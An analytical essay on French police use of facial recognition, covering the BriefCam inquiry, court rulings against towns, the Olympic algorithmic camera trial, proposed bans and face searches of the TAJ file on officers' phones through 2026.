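- The ministry had used video analysis software without first declaring it. The police declared BriefCam on 14 December 2023, a month after Disclose's article, and the gendarmerie on 7 October 2024.
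- It had not assessed the risks to privacy beforehand.
- It had allowed the illegal face search of summer 2023 and had done nothing effective to prevent others.

The CNIL gave the ministry two months to submit the missing documents and to make face searches impossible in all such software. It suggested disabling the function through an administrator account, with an automatic alert if anyone turned it back on. Because so many users were administrators, the alert matters more than the account. The CNIL preferred a version of the software without the function, which BriefCam had announced in December 2023. According to the inspectors, Canon stopped selling the function in France in January 2024.

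The ministry told Saintoul that, as of June 2025, a small number of police services were using BriefCam again, with named and authorised officers. It said that the gendarmerie had not reinstalled the software and that the manufacturer had promised to block the face module in the French version. In *Usage prohibé de logiciels de reconnaissance faciale par les forces de l'ordre*, a parliamentary question of April 2026, Martin says that the inquiry led to the system being shut down, but the ministry's answer to Saintoul contradicts this.

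### The towns in court

Many more towns than national police services had BriefCam's software. The company's European sales director told Disclose that over a hundred French towns had equipped their municipal police with it, and Disclose put the number at nearly 200.

Opponents went to court within days of the disclosures. On 22 November 2023 the administrative court in Caen ordered Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of Normandy municipalities, to delete the data it had obtained with BriefCam. The Conseil d'État overturned that order on 21 December. Rulings in Nice and Lille that November confirmed that the towns of Nice and Roubaix also had the software.

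The clearest defeat for a town came in Moirans, near Grenoble, where La Quadrature du Net had brought the case. In early 2025, the court found the town's use of BriefCam illegal and ordered it to stop (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). Martin quotes the court's objection that the town processed personal data with "no guarantee" protecting residents' privacy. The ruling therefore depended on missing safeguards and did not require proof that the town had run a face search.

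The CNIL reached a similar conclusion after inspecting eight towns. It found no facial recognition, but gave six of them formal notice to correct other breaches. Towns may use the software to count pedestrians or vehicles if they inform the public, and to search recordings when investigators formally request it. In principle, they may not use it to detect offences or unusual gatherings automatically, and municipal officers may not run criminal searches on their own initiative.

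According to the inspectors, investigators sometimes ask a town's camera operators to look through recordings before deciding whether to seize them, and the operators may use the town's own software. The inspectors defended this as practical but conceded that it could raise legal questions. The CNIL's rule appears to forbid it if the operators search without a formal request.

### A failure of rules or of enforcement

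Supporters of regulation can point out that French law already prohibited BriefCam's face searches. Officers had received an instruction to that effect in February 2023, so they would have learned nothing from a new ban. On this view, the ministry needed to enforce the existing rules better. It could have done this cheaply with ordinary measures: getting a lawyer's opinion before buying the software, recording each function used, and naming the software in case files.

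The case raises more doubt about magistrate authorisation, the safeguard that both parliamentary plans relied on. A magistrate was supposed to authorise the software, but officers went eight years without asking, and an inquiry began only after documents were leaked. This is a serious objection to any system that depends on police requesting permission. It also applies to a ban, since officers who do not ask a magistrate can also ignore a prohibition.

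Amnesty's version of the ban would address this because it would also forbid companies to sell the technology. Canon withdrew the function from the French market, which was a more reliable protection than an email telling officers not to use it. A ban on sales in 2018 would have kept the function off police computers, but it would not have fixed the missing declarations or the unrecorded clothing searches.

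The inspectors wrote that the coming AI Act could legitimise controlled facial recognition in investigative software, and that the ministry was already working towards this under French law. An inquiry into an illegal face search had thus produced an argument for legalising such searches, which is consistent with Roux's warning about acting too late.

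## From the Olympic cameras to face searches on police phones, 2023 to 2026

Roux expected facial recognition to reach French streets through the cameras installed there. Before the 2024 Olympics, the authorities were testing algorithmic video surveillance, software that analyses camera images for set events or objects. In June 2024, she told Context that such tests were "paving the way to even more intrusive systems such as facial recognition". She had made a similar argument while parliament was debating the law behind the trial. *French bill on video cameras using AI prompts concern* (Valeski, 2023) reports her view that the bill prepared the ground for more intrusive technology because it would be the first to legalise AI of this kind.

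### Eight events and no faces

The law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse live camera images at sporting, leisure and cultural events, around the venues and on public transport. It left the list of things to detect to a later decree, which settled on eight:

- traffic moving against the flow
- people in a prohibited zone
- crowd movements
- overcrowding
- abandoned packages
- the presence or use of a weapon
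- a person on the ground
- fire

Parliament excluded facial recognition from the bill and set an end date of 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games. Marie-Laure Denis, president of the CNIL, had told senators not to add it. The CNIL accepted the rest of the bill, finding that it contained safeguards to limit the risks to privacy.

Wintics, Videtics, Orange Business and ChapsVision supplied the software. The tests covered Depeche Mode and Black Eyed Peas concerts, a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Lyon, two stations used by people going to see Taylor Swift, and the Cannes Film Festival. Cannes had 884 cameras, or one for every 84 residents.

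### Whether a behavioural alert uses biometric data

The government maintained that the software processed no biometric data. Roux disagreed, telling Valeski that European law counts behavioural characteristics as biometric and that police who receive an alert can still identify the person by hand.

The first half of her objection depends on the rest of the legal definition. As Martin and colleagues quote it in their 2025 bill, data about the body or behaviour are biometric if they "permit or confirm" a person's unique identification. Software that flags someone running against a crowd does not usually produce data that could single out the same runner a week later. A gait template could, but the decree does not list gait. The government's reading of the definition was therefore better, at least for the eight events.

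Her second point is true, though an officer watching an ordinary camera can also recognise someone. The software changes whom the officer looks at. Roux and Noémie Levain of La Quadrature du Net feared that an algorithm detecting people who stay still would pick out homeless people and groups of young people. The decree did not include standing still, but it did include a person on the ground, which could describe someone sleeping rough.

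Matthias Houllier, a co-founder of Wintics, told Context that the company's design made it "absolutely impossible" for users, or even advanced engineers, to adapt the product for facial recognition, and that nobody could reuse crowd detection to recognise a person's walk. The other three suppliers did not respond. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now was less concerned about the current product than about the network of cameras and software around it, which he called "one software update away" from the most invasive surveillance. BriefCam had added face search through a software update in 2018. That update shows that buyers cannot rely on software to keep doing only what it did when they bought it, though it does not refute Houllier, whose company built a different product.

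### Campaigning before the technology arrived

In its petition to the president, Amnesty International France made four demands, the first of which was to end the Olympic camera trial. It also asked France to work for an EU regulation on AI that would prohibit mass surveillance and discriminatory targeting. It called the Olympic law a turning point because no other EU member state had legalised AI-assisted surveillance.

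Campaigners also staged a mock funeral for privacy at the Père-Lachaise cemetery in Paris and held a street action in Poitiers in May 2024. Roux told Context that Amnesty had decided to raise awareness of facial recognition "even if it's not going to be used during the Olympics". This made the campaign harder to explain to the public, because activists who wanted to stop facial recognition were protesting against a trial that excluded it.

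Senator Agnès Canayer said the software would not be at its best for the Games, but that the Games would be "a great playground to experiment with it". Parliament's law commission wanted the experiment to continue after the Games, with the images kept longer, so that operators could test the equipment in every season and at smaller events.

### A trial that outlived the Games

The official evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that the software had done best at spotting people in closed areas or moving against the flow. It was uneven at counting people in dense crowds, and poor at recognising abandoned objects, fires and people who had fallen. Martin and colleagues call the evaluation largely lukewarm, which is fair, since the software did poorly at detecting some of the emergencies that the government had used to justify the trial.

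The results did not determine whether the trial would continue. The Paris police prefect had already told deputies in September 2024 that he favoured making the system permanent. According to Martin and colleagues, he gave no objective data on whether it worked. Parliament voted to extend the trial to 2027 in a law on transport security, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government tried again in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and the trial now runs until the end of 2027.

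Roux was right that the camera experiment would not end with the Games. But the extension covered the same kind of software and kept the legal exclusion of facial recognition.

### Attempts to write a ban into law

On 17 April 2025, deputies from the left-wing party La France insoumise, led by Élisa Martin and Mathilde Panot, tabled bill no. 1317 to prohibit facial recognition. Its single article would add two paragraphs to the 1978 data protection act. The first would forbid anyone from installing, activating or using facial recognition to identify a person uniquely. The second would define the technology as automated processing of facial data that establishes or authenticates a person's identity by comparing the data with a reference database, whether or not the person agrees.

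The text is broader than Roux's usual wording because it is not confined to public spaces, so it would end desk searches of the TAJ as well as live searches on the street. It is narrower than Amnesty's because it does not forbid companies to develop, sell or export the software. It also sets no penalty of its own. It is unclear whether the ban covers authentication, because the definition includes it but the prohibition mentions only identification. The text would probably still allow the Parafe gates, because they compare a traveller with the passport's chip and not with a database.

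The sponsors cite Amnesty's research and its demand for a total ban, but do not say that it helped to draft the bill. They add that facial recognition relies on the same image-analysis algorithms as the Olympic software, often from the same companies, and may only require activating an option. According to domestic intelligence service figures they also cite, 98 per cent of the attacks foiled in France between 2013 and 2019 were stopped through human intelligence. This is weak evidence against facial recognition, because police could not lawfully use it to search live crowds in those years and the figure does not measure what such searches would have added.

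The Assembly sent the bill to its law committee. Opponents of the technology then turned to amendments, which parliament has to consider along with the government's bills. One, tabled in the Assembly, would have added a ban to the 2030 Olympics bill. It again cited Amnesty and accused the government of using a sporting event to introduce intrusive systems and then keep them.

A public order bill of July 2026 prompted a more limited attempt. Automatic number-plate readers also capture the people inside a vehicle. The bill barred police from using those images to search other files but did not expressly forbid facial recognition on them. The Conseil d'État, the state's own legal adviser, had advised the government to add that prohibition, as the amendment in the Assemblée nationale noted. Amnesty had complained of a similar omission in the "global security" bill of 2020. None of these efforts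 produced the general ban that campaigners wanted, and La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) still called for one in November.

### A face search during an identity check

By then the dispute had moved from cameras to police phones. On 16 March 2026 Disclose, working with La Quadrature du Net, reported that officers were using NEO devices, the work phones and tablets issued to police and gendarmes, to photograph people in the street and search for their faces in the TAJ. The deputy Bernalicis writes in *Reconnaissance faciale policière* that the evidence consisted of testimonies, internal documents and technical demonstrations.

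La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) reproduces testimony from Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook, about a police check in central Marseille in April 2025. He said officers pointed large rectangular phones at him and others and took their pictures, without his having to show any papers. The officers saw that his immigration status was in order and left him alone, he said. Disclose interviewed six people in Paris, Marseille and Lyon whom police had photographed over the previous four years, some without their consent. Some were photographed at evictions and protests, including a demonstration in Paris in support of Palestine.

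Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* reports that the German company Cognitec supplies the matching software. It also reports that the TAJ holds 17 million records on people arrested or accused and 48 million on victims, with nine million frontal portraits. A single street search of a file that size can return several wrong faces, and any match is wrong if the person being searched for has no photograph in the file.

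Six testimonies establish that the practice exists in three cities, but not how common it is. To assess its frequency, Disclose relied partly on a 2023 report by the national police inspectorate, which found that officers "very frequently" used the TAJ during identity checks on the street. But officers can also search the TAJ by name, so that finding covers more than face searches.

The other measure is the annual number of face searches. Officers made 375,747 in 2019, according to a parliamentary report cited by The Connexion, about 616,000 in 2021, according to the Assembly's inquiry, and nearly a million in 2024. Disclose says the phones received the function in January 2022. The total therefore grew by some 120,000 a year before the phones could run face searches and by slightly less than 130,000 a year afterwards. This similar growth does not rule out an effect from the phones, because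 street searches may have replaced some that officers would once have made at a desk. But the rise on its own is poor evidence of illegal checks, and Disclose could not determine how many searches were unlawful.

### The police and gendarmerie reply

Disclose argues that the law allows only specially authorised officers to search the TAJ, and only during an investigation, not an ordinary identity check. Misuse of the file can bring a prison sentence and a fine of up to 300,000 euros.

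The interior ministry largely agreed on the law. Its minister, Laurent Nuñez, said in April 2026 that the practice was forbidden and that he had given instructions to stop it. The ministry told La Brèche that facial recognition was authorised in the TAJ "en temps différé", meaning after the event, and that police and gendarmerie services received regular reminders. It did not specify in its answer how much time has to pass. An officer who searches a photograph ten seconds after taking it is technically using a recorded image, but the person is still there and the result determines what happens to them next.

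*L'Essor de la Gendarmerie*, a newspaper for gendarmes, offered a different defence. According to Biometric Update's summary, its editorial describes the tool as an "investigative aid" open only to officers with judicial authorisation, which excludes reservists and volunteers. An internal memo tells users to examine the suggested photographs carefully and never to treat a match as evidence. Since December 2025 the gendarmerie has also had a tool, Citar, to detect improper access to files. The newspaper dates the function's arrival on phones to 2025, while Disclose dates it to 2022. The dates may refer to different forces, since the newspaper was writing about gendarmes.

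These are real controls, but the editorial also lists identity checks among the permitted uses, particularly when someone has no papers or refuses to show them. The minister had called this use illegal. There is a practical case for it, because French law already allows officers to take such a person to a station and hold them for up to four hours, and a search on the spot could spare both sides the journey. Parliament could weigh that argument if the government introduced a bill. For now, the minister and a newspaper close to the gendarmes describe the same rule differently, and an officer on patrol could reasonably be unsure which is right.

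In April, the opposition deputy Martin asked whether the ministry would open an inquiry and ban the devices. The CNIL began inspections of how officers use NEO. On 7 July, Disclose published a second investigation, which another opposition deputy, Antoine Léaument, summarised a week later in *Reconnaissance faciale : une utilisation illégale toujours en cours ?* (2026). Several officers said they still used the function every day, and some had received no recent instruction to stop. A video filmed in Paris on 19 May appeared to show an officer photographing a person and immediately comparing the face with the TAJ.

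Léaument also reports two mistakes. A young woman spent several weeks in immigration detention after officials mistook her for someone else, and prosecutors pursued an environmental activist under a false identity. Officers told Disclose that they used the tool mainly on young people from poor districts, people who looked foreign or belonged to visible minorities, and left-wing or environmental activists. Léaument's party, La France insoumise, had already proposed a ban, and the anonymous officers are not a representative sample. Their accounts still match Amnesty's argument about unequal use more closely than any earlier French evidence. They also show that a minister's reminder may achieve little while the function stays on officers' phones.

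### Protesters in the autumn of 2026

A protest movement that began among secondary school pupils and merged with one against the cost of living created a new use for facial recognition. Demonstrations on 17 October 2026 led to violence and looting in several cities. Two days later, the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, told deputies that police had taken 2,513 people into custody. LCP's *Les violences du 17 octobre s'invitent dans une audition de Gérald Darmanin* (2026) reports that he defended extending some detentions from 48 to 72 hours.

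La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) lists the sources of images available to police: street and shop cameras, drones, and thousands of videos the protesters had posted themselves. Officers can compare faces from any of these sources with the TAJ, which may include people who once passed through a police station but never faced prosecution.

On 2 November La Quadrature du Net wrote that Darmanin had announced the use of facial recognition to identify participants in the movement. The group's summary does not distinguish between searching the TAJ for a person filmed breaking into a shop and searching it for everyone filmed at a march. The first is the retrospective use that the 2012 decree allows. The second would identify people for exercising a right, and no investigation of an offence could justify it.

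Eight days later, Amnesty International France broadened its warning in *État de droit en France* (2026), which declared a "state of alert" over the rule of law six months before national elections. It said that France now showed seven signs of authoritarian practice that Amnesty had identified around the world, including the repression of dissent. Anne Savinel-Barras, the section's president, traced the decline to the 2015 state of emergency, long before the Olympic law.

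Roux's most recent dated statement on facial recognition appears to be her June 2024 interview with Context, when she was Amnesty International France's advocacy lead. She is not on record about the NEO phones or Darmanin's announcement, so any link between those events and her prediction is an inference by others.

### Whether the cameras paved the way

The Olympic law of May 2023 cannot have led to police face searches, which began before it. Police had already been searching the TAJ by face for years, and some services had held BriefCam since 2015. If Disclose's date is correct, face searches also reached police phones 16 months before the law. Events since 2023 therefore only seem to confirm what Roux said, even though France legalised one form of AI surveillance, promised to exclude faces, and three years later was arguing about face searches on every officer's phone.

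The phone searches also don't depend on anything built for the trial. An officer needs only a handset and the TAJ, while the Olympic software needs fixed cameras and scans for fires and crowds. The two could be used together if a camera alert led a patrol to someone whose face the officers then searched. That would be a modern form of the manual identification Roux described in 2023, but none of the testimonies reported by La Brèche and Biometric Update begins with such an alert.

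Her prediction is more convincing as a claim about politics, that the trial would accustom parliament to algorithmic surveillance of public places and so make facial recognition easier to propose later. The trial's repeated extensions fit this reading, and La Quadrature du Net wrote in its March 2026 guide to identity checks that the government was in more and more of a hurry to legalise facial recognition. But the senators who wanted to authorise live face searches had made their proposals in 2022, before the Olympic law existed. Pressure from police who wanted to find suspects would explain both the trial and the proposals, even if neither led to the other.

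The face searches on police phones support Roux's warning about timing better than they support her account of how facial recognition would arrive. When she argued in June 2024 for acting before police used the technology, officers had probably been carrying it for more than two years. The street cameras will provide a fairer test of that account when the trial expires at the end of 2027, because parliament will then have to decide whether to keep the exclusion of facial recognition if it renews the trial again.
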